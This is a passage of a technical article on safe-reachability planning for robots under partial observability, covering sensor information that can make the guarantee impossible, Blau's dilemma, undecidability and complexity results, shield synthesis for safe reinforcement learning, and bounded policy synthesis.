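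So for any positive risk, some number of unlucky readings breaks the limit. A longer horizon gives the robot more time to reach its goal but also allows longer sequences of misleading readings. The robot can avoid them by reaching a goal belief first, since nothing after that counts toward the objective. As a result, if the robot gets a reading only when it asks for one, a policy of grasping the cup with the left hand and never checking is valid, but requiring a check before the task counts as finished makes the policy invalid.

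Sensors with continuous readings can make the requirement stricter still. Suppose a force sensor's reading has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if the robot is safe and on 1 if it has hit something. The likelihood ratio of a reading $x$ is $e^{x-1/2}$, which has no upper bound. With a prior risk of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.2, every reading above about 6.02 breaks the limit. Such a reading occurs only about once in a billion attempts, but its probability is positive, and the same argument works for any positive prior risk. Even with a very noisy sensor of this kind, the requirement therefore forbids all risk, as it does with a perfect alarm. Wang and colleagues leave continuous observations to future work. With continuous readings, the designer would have to cap or group extreme values, or use a plan that leaves out rare observations.

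### Two doors

In the cases so far, better sensors have made the requirement harder to meet because they reveal problems that the robot cannot act on. A sensor that is not good enough can also make the requirement harder to meet.

Suppose the cup is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The robot can listen as often as it likes, and each signal points to the correct door with probability 0.8. It can then open one door, which must be the correct one with probability above 0.9. Opening a door ends the task, and the robot does not observe the result. There are no unsafe states.

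Each signal for a door multiplies the odds for that door by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each signal for the other door divides them by 4. Only the lead matters, meaning the number of signals for one door minus the number for the other. With a lead of $d$, the belief in the leading door is

$$\frac{4^d}{4^d+1}.$$

A lead of one gives 0.8, which is too low, and a lead of two gives 16/17, or about 0.94. The robot therefore has to listen until one door leads by two.

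If the signals alternate between the doors, the lead goes from one to zero and back, and the belief never exceeds 0.8. This path has positive probability at every horizon, so no valid policy exists.

In practice the robot would almost always finish. Starting from a lead of zero, two signals either agree, which is enough for the robot to decide, or disagree, which returns the lead to zero. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The robot is still undecided after ten signals with probability $0.32^5$, or about 0.003, and after twenty with probability about one in 90,000. A robot that listens up to ten times and then guesses if necessary needs about three signals on average. It opens the correct door in 94% of runs, which meets a requirement of more than 90% on average.

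In this example, a small change in sensor accuracy can determine whether a valid policy exists. If each signal is correct 91% of the time, listening once before opening a door is a valid policy. At 90% or below, a lead of one never gives a belief above 0.9, and no policy is valid at any horizon. The more accurate sensor helps because the robot uses it before opening a door.

The designer can also get a valid policy without improving the sensor, by hiding some of its data. Suppose a single action collects five signals and reports only which door got the majority. With 80% accuracy for each signal, the majority is correct with probability

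$$0.8^5+5(0.8^4)(0.2)+10(0.8^3)(0.2^2)\approx0.942.$$

The robot's belief after one such report is 0.942, so it can open the door at once, and the policy is valid. In about a quarter of runs, the majority is only three to two. A robot that saw the individual signals in those runs would have a belief of 0.8 and would not be allowed to open the door. The majority report combines these doubtful cases with the clear ones, and the average belief is high enough to meet the requirement.

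A safe-reachability guarantee therefore depends on how detailed the observation model is. A robot that uses the majority report opens the correct door about as often as one that listens up to ten times, but it uses more signals.

### An earlier dispute over harmful information

Operations researchers encountered a similar difficulty in *chance-constrained programming*, where the goal is to find the cheapest plan that violates a condition with at most a given probability. Usually, a decision maker who faces no opponents cannot lose on average by learning something, because they can always ignore it. But Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which partial information had a negative expected value and perfect information had an even lower one.

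Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty*, explain the effect with a climate policy example. Climate sensitivity, or how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, may be 2, 3 or 4°C, each with probability one third. A mild policy keeps warming below the target only if the sensitivity is 2°C, a medium policy succeeds at 2 or 3°C, and a strict policy succeeds in all three cases. The probability of exceeding the target may be at most 50%.

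Without further information, the medium policy is the cheapest acceptable one, with a risk of one third. If the government learns the true sensitivity first, each policy's risk becomes 0 or 1, and the government must choose the policy that succeeds. If the three policies cost 1, 2 and 6, the average cost rises from 2 to (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3, so the government would pay to avoid learning the sensitivity.

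Learning may also make compliance impossible. If even the strict policy failed at 4°C, the medium policy would still be acceptable before learning the sensitivity, but no policy would be acceptable after learning that it was 4°C. Schmidt and colleagues credit this observation to a 1971 paper by Eisner, Kaplan and Soden. More generally, if nobody could meet such a target with certainty beforehand, perfect information makes it impossible to guarantee.

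Both problems appear in the cup example. Fitting a better sensor to the right hand leaves the robot with no valid policy. If the robot chooses the most rewarding valid policy, unplugging the left hand's sensor raises the expected reward for the cup from $0.85R$ to $0.9R$, so that sensor has a value of $-0.05R$. An ordinary decision maker could ignore a reading, but the robot cannot, because the objective applies to a belief that already includes the reading.

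The effect also occurs in Schmidt and colleagues' example of partial learning, in which each message leaves a spread of possible sensitivities. To keep the risk at 50%, the policy has to succeed up to a sensitivity of about 3°C before learning, about 2°C after a good message, and about 4°C after a bad one. The costs are therefore the same as in the simple example.

Blau's paper started a long exchange. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975) that Blau had only sketched his wider objections to the method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson sided with Blau in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. According to Schmidt and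 colleagues, a 1986 analysis by Irving LaValle rigorously confirmed the problem.

In 1985, Jagannathan had proposed solving this problem by maximising a utility that depends on both the cost and the probability of a violation, so that information never has negative value. In *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987), LaValle objected that this solves a different problem and so does not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan answered in *Response* (1987) that LaValle had relied on an incorrectly stated result, and gave a counterexample. In the same issue, Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

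Schmidt and colleagues trace the effect to the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which says that someone who prefers plan A to plan B should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether they carry out their chosen plan or face a third gamble. A limit on probability can reverse this preference. Suppose the risk limit is 0.2, A has a risk of 0.15, B has a risk of 0.05, and A costs less than B. Both plans meet the limit, so A is better. If heads leads to a gamble with a risk of 0.3 and tails to the chosen plan, the overall risk is 0.225 with A and 0.175 with B, so only B meets the limit.

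In 1988, Peter Wakker proved that information can harm a decision maker who violates this axiom, correctly anticipates their own later choices, and ignores past outcomes and options that are no longer available. The every-path requirement meets the last condition because whether a belief satisfies it doesn't depend on what might have happened on other paths.

A limit on the average avoids the problem by dropping that condition. In the climate example, the average risk can be as high as 50%, so the cheapest plan is to do nothing if the sensitivity is 4°C and to meet the target in the other two cases. The average risk is then only one third. Schmidt and colleagues find this recommendation questionable, because the government is allowed to give up on the target after bad news only because it would have met the target after better news. The rover that drives through the tunnel after a "rocky"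 reading behaves the same way. So a designer who sets a fixed limit on probability has to accept either that information can be harmful or that the policy may take large risks after bad news.

When the tolerance is zero, limiting the average and limiting every path are the same requirement, because an average of probabilities is zero only if each of them is zero. A fixed plan that meets this requirement without a sensor still meets it with any sensor. *How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning* (Schreyer and Held, 2020) reaches a related conclusion for climate targets whose violation no saving elsewhere can offset. The version with a tolerated probability violates the independence axiom, while the strict version does not. But the strict version may be impossible to meet, because nobody can rule out a very high climate sensitivity. Similarly, a robot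 may be unable to meet a zero limit on collisions if its imperfect sensors can't rule out an obstacle.

Schmidt and colleagues prefer to drop the fixed limit and minimise a weighted sum of cost and risk. This objective is an expected utility, so information never has negative value. They concede that the weight is hard to choose, as are the penalties for robots. Schreyer and Held object that a weighted sum lets large enough savings compensate for exceeding the target, which a fixed limit is meant to prevent.

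### Acting on a warning

The best argument for the every-path requirement is that an agent should act on the evidence it has. Suppose a robot has grasped a cup of hot tea with its left hand, got a negative reading, and now believes with probability 0.28 that it hit the storage. The risk of 0.10 before the grasp would not justify carrying on, because that figure included runs with a positive reading, and the robot now knows that this is not one of them.

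But this argument supports a rule about what to do after the reading, such as stopping until someone has inspected the arm. The safe-reachability objective instead rules out the grasp that led to the reading. Stopping afterwards cannot satisfy the objective, because the path has already failed. Ruling out the grasp makes sense if the doubt itself causes serious problems, for instance because nobody can inspect the arm or the robot cannot stop safely. If a quick inspection would resolve the doubt, the robot has given up 5% of its cups for little benefit.

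The requirement works better when the sensor warns the robot before it reaches the danger. Suppose a cabinet blocks one of two passages, each equally likely, and the robot must get through with a collision probability below 0.2. Without a sensor, either passage has a risk of 0.5, so no policy is valid. With a camera that identifies the blocked passage correctly 90% of the time, the passage that looks clear has a risk of 0.1 after either reading, so the robot can take it. The every-path requirement also prevents the robot from entering a passage that the camera reports as blocked, whereas a limit on average risk might allow the robot to enter if the route was short enough.

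If the robot also has a bumper that registers some collisions and never gives a false alarm, the policy with the camera is no longer valid. Looking again with the camera doesn't help, because some risk always remains. The bumper still helps the operator because it lets the robot stop before it pushes the cabinet over, but it provides information after the collision, whereas the camera provides it while the robot can still choose another passage.

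A designer can sometimes repair the objective by counting a safe way of giving up as reaching the goal. In the two-door problem, the robot could then leave both doors closed and call for help, so the alternating signals would no longer be an obstacle. But calling for help immediately would also be valid, so the designer would need a reward for opening the correct door. This repair does not work for the left hand, because the negative reading makes the belief unsafe before the robot can stop. In that case, the designer would have to limit the risk of future actions instead of the probability that something has already gone wrong.

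Irreversible damage alone is not a good reason to prefer Wang and colleagues' objective to an average limit, although they stress it when recommending the objective for disaster rescue and autonomous driving. If a rescue robot learns that it has crushed something only after doing so, a stricter limit on its belief at that point cannot undo the damage, and the cup example shows that it may not prevent any either. The case for driving is stronger when a car detects a possible pedestrian early enough to brake. The requirement then prevents the car from driving on just because most other readings would have meant an empty road. The thresholds must still be achievable after every sequence of readings in the model, including long runs of false alarms, which requires that slowing down or stopping remain a safe option throughout.

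## What can be decided, and at what computational cost

If the robot may take any number of steps, no program can determine, for every model and every choice of thresholds, whether a valid policy exists. With a fixed horizon, a program can always determine this, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the horizon. Tasks that allow no risk and require reaching the goal with probability 1 are decidable even without a fixed horizon, because the exact probabilities don't matter.

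### No limit on the number of steps

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the correct answer for every input in finite time. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can always tell whether some plan has a success probability above a given threshold. Their undecidability results also cover avoiding given states, several ways of adding up rewards over unlimited time, and approximate versions of these problems. The journal version is *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

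The proof adapts an older result about *probabilistic automata*, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, and it accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. The probability that it accepts the word $a_1a_2\dots a_n$ is

$$\pi^{\mathsf T}\,T_{a_1}T_{a_2}\cdots T_{a_n}\,\eta,$$

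where $\pi$ is the starting distribution, $T_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for letter $a$, and $\eta$ is a vector with 1 for each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The *emptiness problem* asks whether any word has an acceptance probability above a threshold $\lambda$.

The safe-reachability problem contains the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata as a special case. Suppose a robot's sensor gives the same reading in every state. The robot's states are those of the automaton, its actions are the letters, its goal states are the accepting states, and no state is unsafe. Because the reading never varies, a policy is a fixed sequence of letters, or a word, and has only one execution path. The belief at the end of that path assigns the goal states a total probability equal to the word's acceptance probability. With $1-\delta_1=\lambda$, a valid policy exists if and only if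 some word has an acceptance probability above $\lambda$. An algorithm that could always tell whether a valid policy exists would therefore solve the emptiness problem, which is impossible.

There is only one path here, so requiring success on every path is the same as requiring it on average. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* also notes that the undecidability result covers agents that observe nothing.

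The emptiness problem is undecidable because probabilities can encode the *Post Correspondence Problem*, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The puzzle starts with a few kinds of tile, each with one string of digits on top and another below. The goal is to lay tiles in a row, using each kind any number of times, so that the top strings, read across, match the bottom strings. With the tiles 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, the row "first, third, second, third" gives 101110011 on both lines.

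In one standard construction, each tile becomes a letter. The probability of being in a certain state stores a string as the digits of a number between 0 and 1, and each letter changes this probability in the same way that adding the tile's digits would change the number. If $p$ and $q$ are the numbers for the top and bottom lines, the automaton can run several copies of the calculation and accept with probability

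$$\tfrac14(1-p^2)+\tfrac14(1-q^2)+\tfrac12\,pq=\tfrac12-\tfrac14(p-q)^2.$$

This equals one half only if the two lines match. A small bonus that shrinks with every tile can raise the value above one half for matching rows while leaving it below one half for all others.

The emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata is undecidable even for very small automata. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) showed this for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the starting distribution varies. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, he reduced the size to seven states and five letters. An automaton of that size corresponds to a robot with seven states, five actions and no useful sensor.

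Accepting a rough answer does not make the problem decidable either. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved the stronger result that no algorithm can always tell whether some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99 or no word has one above 0.01, even given a guarantee that one of the two is true. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, by Fijalkow, gives a simplified construction for this result.

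### Every valid policy has a finite horizon

Although the problem is undecidable, a program can find a valid policy whenever one exists. It can do this by trying longer and longer horizons, because a valid policy always finishes within some fixed number of steps.

To see why, take a valid policy and cut each path of its tree at the first goal belief. Suppose the resulting tree were infinite. The root has finitely many branches, one for each possible observation, so at least one would lead to an infinite subtree. The same would hold at the root of that subtree, and so on. Following these branches would give an endless sequence of observations in which no goal belief occurs. But that sequence would be one of the policy's execution paths, so the policy would not be valid. The tree is therefore finite, and its longest path gives the horizon. This argument is called *König's lemma*.

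A program can test horizons 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each test is a finite calculation, exact if the numbers in the model are fractions. If a valid policy exists, the search eventually finds one. Otherwise the search runs forever, unless someone stops it after proving by other means that no valid policy exists. Such a proof is easy for the two-cell robot.

No formula can compute, for every POMDP, a horizon beyond which the program can stop searching. Such a formula would make the problem decidable, because the program could search up to that horizon and then stop. This holds even for models as small as Rote's. Wang and colleagues search up to a limit that the user sets, so a failed search rules out valid policies only within that limit.

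### A fixed horizon

With at most $h$ actions left, a belief $b$ allows a valid policy in exactly two cases. Either $b$ is already a goal belief, or $b$ is safe, $h$ is at least 1, and the following holds:

$$\exists a\;\;\forall o \text{ with }\Pr(o\mid b,a)>0:\;\; b^{a,o}\text{ allows a valid policy with } h-1 \text{ actions left},$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. A program can apply this rule recursively. Unlike a planner with a limit on average cost, it can treat each observation separately, because valid policies for the separate branches combine into a valid policy for the whole.

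Splitting the problem greatly reduces the work. For the two-cell robot with ten steps, a full policy tree specifies 1,023 actions, so there are $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible trees. The recursive program examines at most 1.4 million beliefs. But two actions and two readings multiply the number of beliefs by four at every step, so at horizon 20 the maximum is 1.5 trillion.

The program needs little memory, since it can examine one path at a time and store only the beliefs along it. The length of the fractions in those beliefs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input.

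The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, which makes it *PSPACE-complete*. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves this for POMDPs with expected costs. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) extends the classification to other kinds of policy and to compressed models.

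The every-path version is hard because it can encode logical formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. An example is the formula "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, both ($x$ or $y$) and ($x$ or not $y$) are true". The robot first chooses whether $x$ is true. A coin flip then sets $y$, and the robot sees the result. The hidden state is one of the two clauses, each equally likely, and the robot reaches the goal if that clause is true.

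If the robot makes $x$ true, both clauses are true, and its belief in the goal is 1 whatever the coin shows. If it makes $x$ false, one clause is false after either result, and the belief is 0.5. If the belief must exceed 0.5, the robot therefore has to make $x$ true. With $m$ clauses, the belief must exceed $1-1/m$, so a single false clause violates the requirement. A valid policy exists exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

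All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contrasts this with planning for a team whose members observe separately. For such teams, even the finite-horizon problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

PSPACE-completeness requires the input to be at least about as long as the horizon. This holds if the designer writes the horizon as a row of tally marks, or if the horizon is no larger than the number of states. But a horizon of one million takes only seven decimal digits to write. Storing a path of one million beliefs then takes memory exponential in the length of the input, so the argument above no longer works. Even when checking that a policy exists needs little memory, storing the policy may need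 much more, because it can have exponentially many branches.

### When no risk is acceptable

Suppose the designer allows only beliefs that give unsafe states a probability of exactly zero. A belief of 0.001 in a collision is then as unacceptable as a belief of 0.9. What matters is the *belief support*, the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. If the robot takes action $a$ from support $B$ and observes $o$, the new support is

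$$B'=\{s' \mid Z(s',a,o)>0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

This update depends only on which transitions and readings are possible. It needs no visit flag, because if the probability of being unsafe is zero at every step, the probability of ever being unsafe is also zero.

A program can compute exactly where the robot can stay safe because the number of supports is finite, even though there are infinitely many beliefs. It starts with the set of all supports that contain no unsafe state. It then removes any support where every action could produce an observation that leads outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any support that remains, the robot has an action that keeps it in the set.

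Even with strict safety, the problem remains undecidable if the goal requirement keeps a probability threshold such as 0.9. The automaton has no unsafe states, so the safety requirement does not restrict it. To make the problem decidable, the goal requirement must also drop its threshold, so that the robot finishes only when every state in its support is a goal state.

The number of supports is finite but can be enormous. A set of $n$ states has $2^n-1$ non-empty subsets, which is about a billion for $n=30$. If each state produces a fixed observation, only states with the same observation can be in a support together, so the count depends mostly on how many states share an observation. In the benchmarks of *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020), a maze with 65 states and four observations and a patrol problem with 13,021 states and 8,584 observations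 each have about $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports.

### Probability 1 is not the same as every path

Junges and colleagues look for a policy that enters an unsafe state with probability 0 and reaches a goal state with probability 1. They call the second requirement "almost-sure" reachability. It is weaker than "sure" reachability, which requires every path to reach the goal. For example, a robot that keeps trying to leave its cell despite slipping wheels succeeds with probability 1, but not on the endless path where every attempt fails.

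In the stricter version, where the robot must reach the goal on every path, it never needs to revisit a support on the same path, so the number of supports limits the number of steps. A policy that reaches the goal with probability 1, but not on every path, may have no such limit.

A still weaker requirement is that policies exist whose success probability is as close to 1 as desired. For example, the robot at the two doors can bring its success probability closer to 1 by listening longer before it chooses. Deciding whether such policies exist is again undecidable, even for agents that observe nothing. The problem is NP-complete if policies may use only a small amount of memory, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

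Almost-sure reachability is decidable but *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that algorithms can solve it in exponential time and none can do much better on all inputs. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states.

### Computing a winning region

A support is *winning* if some policy from it avoids all unsafe states and reaches the goal with probability 1. A *winning region* is a set of such supports. For the region to be useful to a robot, every support in it must have an action that cannot lead outside the region, and a sequence of such actions and possible observations that leads to the goal. If chance diverts the robot from this sequence, it is still inside the region and can try again. Since each attempt has at least a fixed positive probability of success, the probability of failing forever is zero.

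Junges and colleagues build on a 2016 method by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelik and Jessica Davies, which translates the search into a logical formula. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula, then does the searching. The formula has variables for three kinds of fact:

- whether the policy may take a given action after a given observation;
- whether the robot can reach a given state under that policy;
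- whether a given state has a path to the goal of at most a given length.

The constraints exclude unsafe states, count every successor of a reachable state as reachable, and require a path to the goal from every reachable state. The method finds policies that depend only on the current observation. A designer can add memory by enlarging the model, but has to guess in advance how much memory and what path length will be enough.

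A small maze shows why a policy may need memory. Three corridors look the same to the robot, and the cheese lies at the end of the middle one. The robot has to go north in the two outer corridors and south in the middle one. No policy that reacts only to the current observation can do both.

Junges and colleagues solve this with *shortcuts*. The solver first finds a simple policy that wins from the ends of the top passage. It stores this policy as a single new action, which leads to the goal from states where the policy wins and to an unsafe state from all others. In the next round, the solver finds that a robot in an outer corridor can go north and then use the shortcut. Each round may enlarge the winning region, and the robot's memory grows only where needed.

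The algorithm also replaces the fixed path lengths with real numbers that must decrease towards the goal. This requires an *SMT solver*, which handles inequalities between numbers as well as true-or-false variables. To save space, the algorithm stores only the largest winning supports, since a robot that can win without knowing which of five states it is in can also win if it has narrowed them down to three. However, a robot that can win from each of two states when it knows which one it is in may not be able to win when it is unsure.

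Junges and colleagues compared the algorithm with the 2016 method and with a standard program that represents all supports compactly as decision diagrams. Each run had 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table gives times in seconds for six of the 12 test problems.

| Problem | States | Supports | Shortcuts: winning region | Shortcuts: policy from the start | 2016 method, best settings | Decision diagrams |
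|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rocks, small | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
| Collecting rocks, large | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 753 | 226 | time-out | time-out |
| Rover that must recharge | 270 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
| Evading a faster robot | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | 613 | 576 | 270 | time-out |
| Avoiding patrols | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 745 | 40 | 53 | time-out |
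| Maze with traps | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | out of memory |

The new algorithm finished on all 12 problems, and the method using decision diagrams finished on three. The 2016 method finished on 11, but only after Junges and colleagues had searched for the best memory size and path length for each problem. With one reasonable setting for every problem, it found policies for four. It was still faster than the new algorithm on the problem of evading the robot, where the new algorithm's shortcuts added work without much benefit.

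The shortcut algorithm can stop before it has found every winning support. Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest possible region on their benchmarks. However, the decision-diagram method was the only one in the comparison guaranteed to find this region, and it finished on just three problems.

These results do not apply to every robot task. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen example, the robot can never rule out a collision, so no policy wins in the strict sense. A designer who wants the robot to cross the kitchen has to accept probability thresholds, which make the problem harder to solve.

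### Winning regions as shields

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards by trying out actions, including harmful ones. A *shield* blocks harmful actions before the agent takes them. In a POMDP, the shield tracks the belief support and allows an action only if every possible next observation leads to a support in the winning region. The agent can choose freely among the allowed actions.

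A shield cannot make the agent reach the goal, since the agent might stay inside the region forever. Junges and colleagues prove that an agent which keeps trying all allowed actions reaches the goal with probability 1, but their result does not bound the number of steps this takes.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested these shields on six simulated problems with five learning algorithms. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. The following figures are averages over the six problems for the REINFORCE algorithm, which trained for 5,000 episodes and could violate the safety requirement at most once per episode.

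| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, because Carr and colleagues computed the shields from the same transitions that the simulator used. They confirm that the software works, but they don't show how safe a robot with an incorrect model would be. The last two rows are more informative. An agent that loses its shield suddenly has never learned which actions to avoid, whereas one that loses it gradually learns from some bad outcomes.

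Shields also sped up learning where mistakes were common. In the maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it received the reward it needed to learn from. In the task of evading the faster robot, an agent that moved at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield hardly improved the trained agent.

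That problem also shows a drawback of allowing no risk, because the shield blocks even moves that are very unlikely to cause a collision. In the recharging problem, the shield sends the rover back to a station whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. If episodes are very short, an unshielded rover does better, because by taking that risk it often reaches its destination in under 13 steps. This kind of shield doesn't take into account how likely each outcome is, so a designer cannot use it to allow a small risk.

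The same property makes shields robust to wrong probabilities. A shield remains correct if the wheels slip in 11% of attempts instead of 5%, provided the model includes slipping. For safety alone, the model may contain transitions that never happen, since these only make the shield more cautious. (One sentence in Carr and colleagues reverses this, but their formal definition is correct.) If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model needs exactly the right set of possible transitions, because its only route to the goal could otherwise depend on a transition that never happens.

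More recent work is aimed at reducing the computation needed to construct shields for large problems. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), for example, builds them from parts.

### POMDPs that sometimes reveal their state

Supports are enough for reaching a goal with probability 1, but not for all tasks that go on forever. Suppose a robot starts in a safe room and at each step may slip through a one-way door without noticing. After the first step, its support always contains both rooms. The probability that it is still in the safe room shrinks towards zero, but the support does not show this. A program that uses only supports can therefore be wrong about whether the robot can stay out of the other room in the long run. Even for tasks as simple as "from some point on, never visit these states again", it is undecidable whether some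 policy succeeds with probability 1.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) restores decidability by limiting how long such uncertainty can build up. It calls a POMDP *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. In a *strongly revealing* POMDP, every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. For example, a robot listening for a tiger behind one of two doors might occasionally hear a sound that shows for certain which door the tiger is behind.

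For strongly revealing POMDPs, an algorithm that examines only the belief supports gives the correct answer for a broad class of tasks on infinite runs, including every task expressible in linear temporal logic. The problem is EXPTIME-complete. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the same approach works for simpler tasks, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often, but some combinations of requirements remain undecidable.

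For example, suppose a robot repeats a gamble forever and succeeds if it loses only finitely often. If it waits for $n$ identical signals in a row before a gamble, its chance of losing that gamble is $1/2^n$. By waiting for one signal in the first round, two in the second and so on, it keeps the expected number of losses to at most $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$, so it loses only finitely often with probability 1. However, its belief support is the same after one signal as after a hundred, and no policy with a fixed amount of memory succeeds.

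These results concern success with probability 1 and do not carry over to thresholds that must be met on every path, because some paths never produce the occasional revealing signals. If the signal is equally likely to be absent in every state, its absence gives the robot no information about its state, so on those paths the robot faces the same problem as the automaton. The problem remains undecidable even if any robot that learns its state has an easy route to the goal.

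Belly and colleagues also suggest a test for ordinary POMDPs. The designer adds a small chance of a revealing signal to every transition and runs the algorithm on the modified model. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 there, none succeeds in the original, because an agent could ignore the extra signals. The test does not work for safe-reachability objectives, because the agent cannot ignore the signals under them. Like a perfect sensor, the added signals can leave the two-cell robot with no valid policy, even if it had one before.

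## Bounded policy synthesis: finding a complete policy with a constraint solver

With a fixed horizon, a program can decide whether a valid policy exists by trying every action at every belief, but the number of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. Wang and colleagues published *bounded policy synthesis* together with the objective in 2018 as a way to avoid examining most of them. The algorithm uses a constraint solver to find one path on which the robot succeeds, then checks whether the robot can also succeed after every other reading it might get along the way.

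### The goal-constrained belief space

The problem of the cabinet that blocks one of two passages, each equally likely, shows which beliefs the algorithm can skip. Suppose that the robot must get through with both tolerances at 0.2, and that it has four actions:

- *Glance* checks the left passage only. If the cabinet is there, the reading is "cabinet" 60% of the time and "nothing" otherwise. If the left passage is clear, the reading is always "nothing".
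- *Scan* checks both passages and names the blocked one correctly 90% of the time.
- *Go left* and *go right* take the robot through that passage, or into the cabinet if it is there. After either one, further actions change nothing and reveal nothing.

With two actions, the robot can follow 32 execution paths and reach 17 different beliefs. These beliefs form the *reachable belief space*. Many solvers that maximise reward already search only this space rather than every possible belief.

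Only three of the 32 paths satisfy the objective. In one, the robot glances, sees the cabinet and goes right. In the other two, it scans and then takes whichever passage looks clear, with one path for each reading. The three paths contain only six beliefs, including the first and last. These beliefs form the *goal-constrained belief space*, the set of beliefs that lie on at least one path satisfying the objective.

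A search for a valid policy can ignore beliefs outside the goal-constrained space, because every path of a valid policy satisfies the objective. But the space also contains beliefs that no valid policy visits. The belief after a glance and a "cabinet" reading is one of the six, although no valid policy glances first when only two actions are allowed. This is because the reading could be "nothing", which leaves a probability of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, that the cabinet is on the left, and neither passage is then safe enough.

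A belief therefore stays in the space if any sequence of readings, however unlikely, leads from it to a goal belief in time. If the robot may take three actions, the belief of 0.29 enters the space, because a second look might reveal the cabinet. Noisy sensors make many such sequences possible, so in some problems the goal-constrained space may be almost as large as the set of safe beliefs the robot can reach. Wang and colleagues expect it to be much smaller in general, but they do not measure its size.

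With a bounded horizon, the space is finite, but *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Boolean and Quantitative Objectives* (Wang et al., 2019) notes that listing all its beliefs generally takes a lot of computation. Bounded policy synthesis instead describes the space with a formula.

### One successful path as a formula

The formula for horizon $k$ has three parts:

$$\Phi_k=\underbrace{(b_0=b_{\mathit{init}})}_{\text{start}}\;\wedge\;\underbrace{\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\big(b_i=\mathcal T_B(b_{i-1},a_i,o_i)\big)}_{\text{belief updates}}\;\wedge\;\underbrace{\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\Big(b_i\in\mathit{Dest}\wedge\bigwedge_{j<i}b_j\in\mathit{Safe}\Big)}_{\text{objective}}.$$

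The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $\mathcal T_B$ is the belief update by Bayes' rule. The unknowns are the actions $a_i$, the readings $o_i$ and the beliefs $b_i$. Any values that make the formula true describe a path on which the robot reaches a goal belief within $k$ steps and has only safe beliefs before reaching it. The method of writing a search for a finite run as a formula comes from *bounded model checking*, a technique for verifying hardware and software.

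The readings are unknowns, just like the actions, so the solver can assign them any values that satisfy the constraints. A solution therefore shows only that the robot could succeed if it happened to get those readings.

Bayes' rule includes a division, which complicates the arithmetic, but an encoding can leave it out. Let $w_i(s)$ be the probability of getting the first $i$ readings and being in state $s$. Each update is then only a weighted sum,

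$$w_i(s')=Z(s',a_i,o_i)\sum_s T(s,a_i,s')\,w_{i-1}(s),$$

and a belief is safe when $\sum_{s\ \text{unsafe}}w_i(s)<\delta_2\sum_s w_i(s)$. The strict inequality also rules out impossible readings, since they would make both sides zero.

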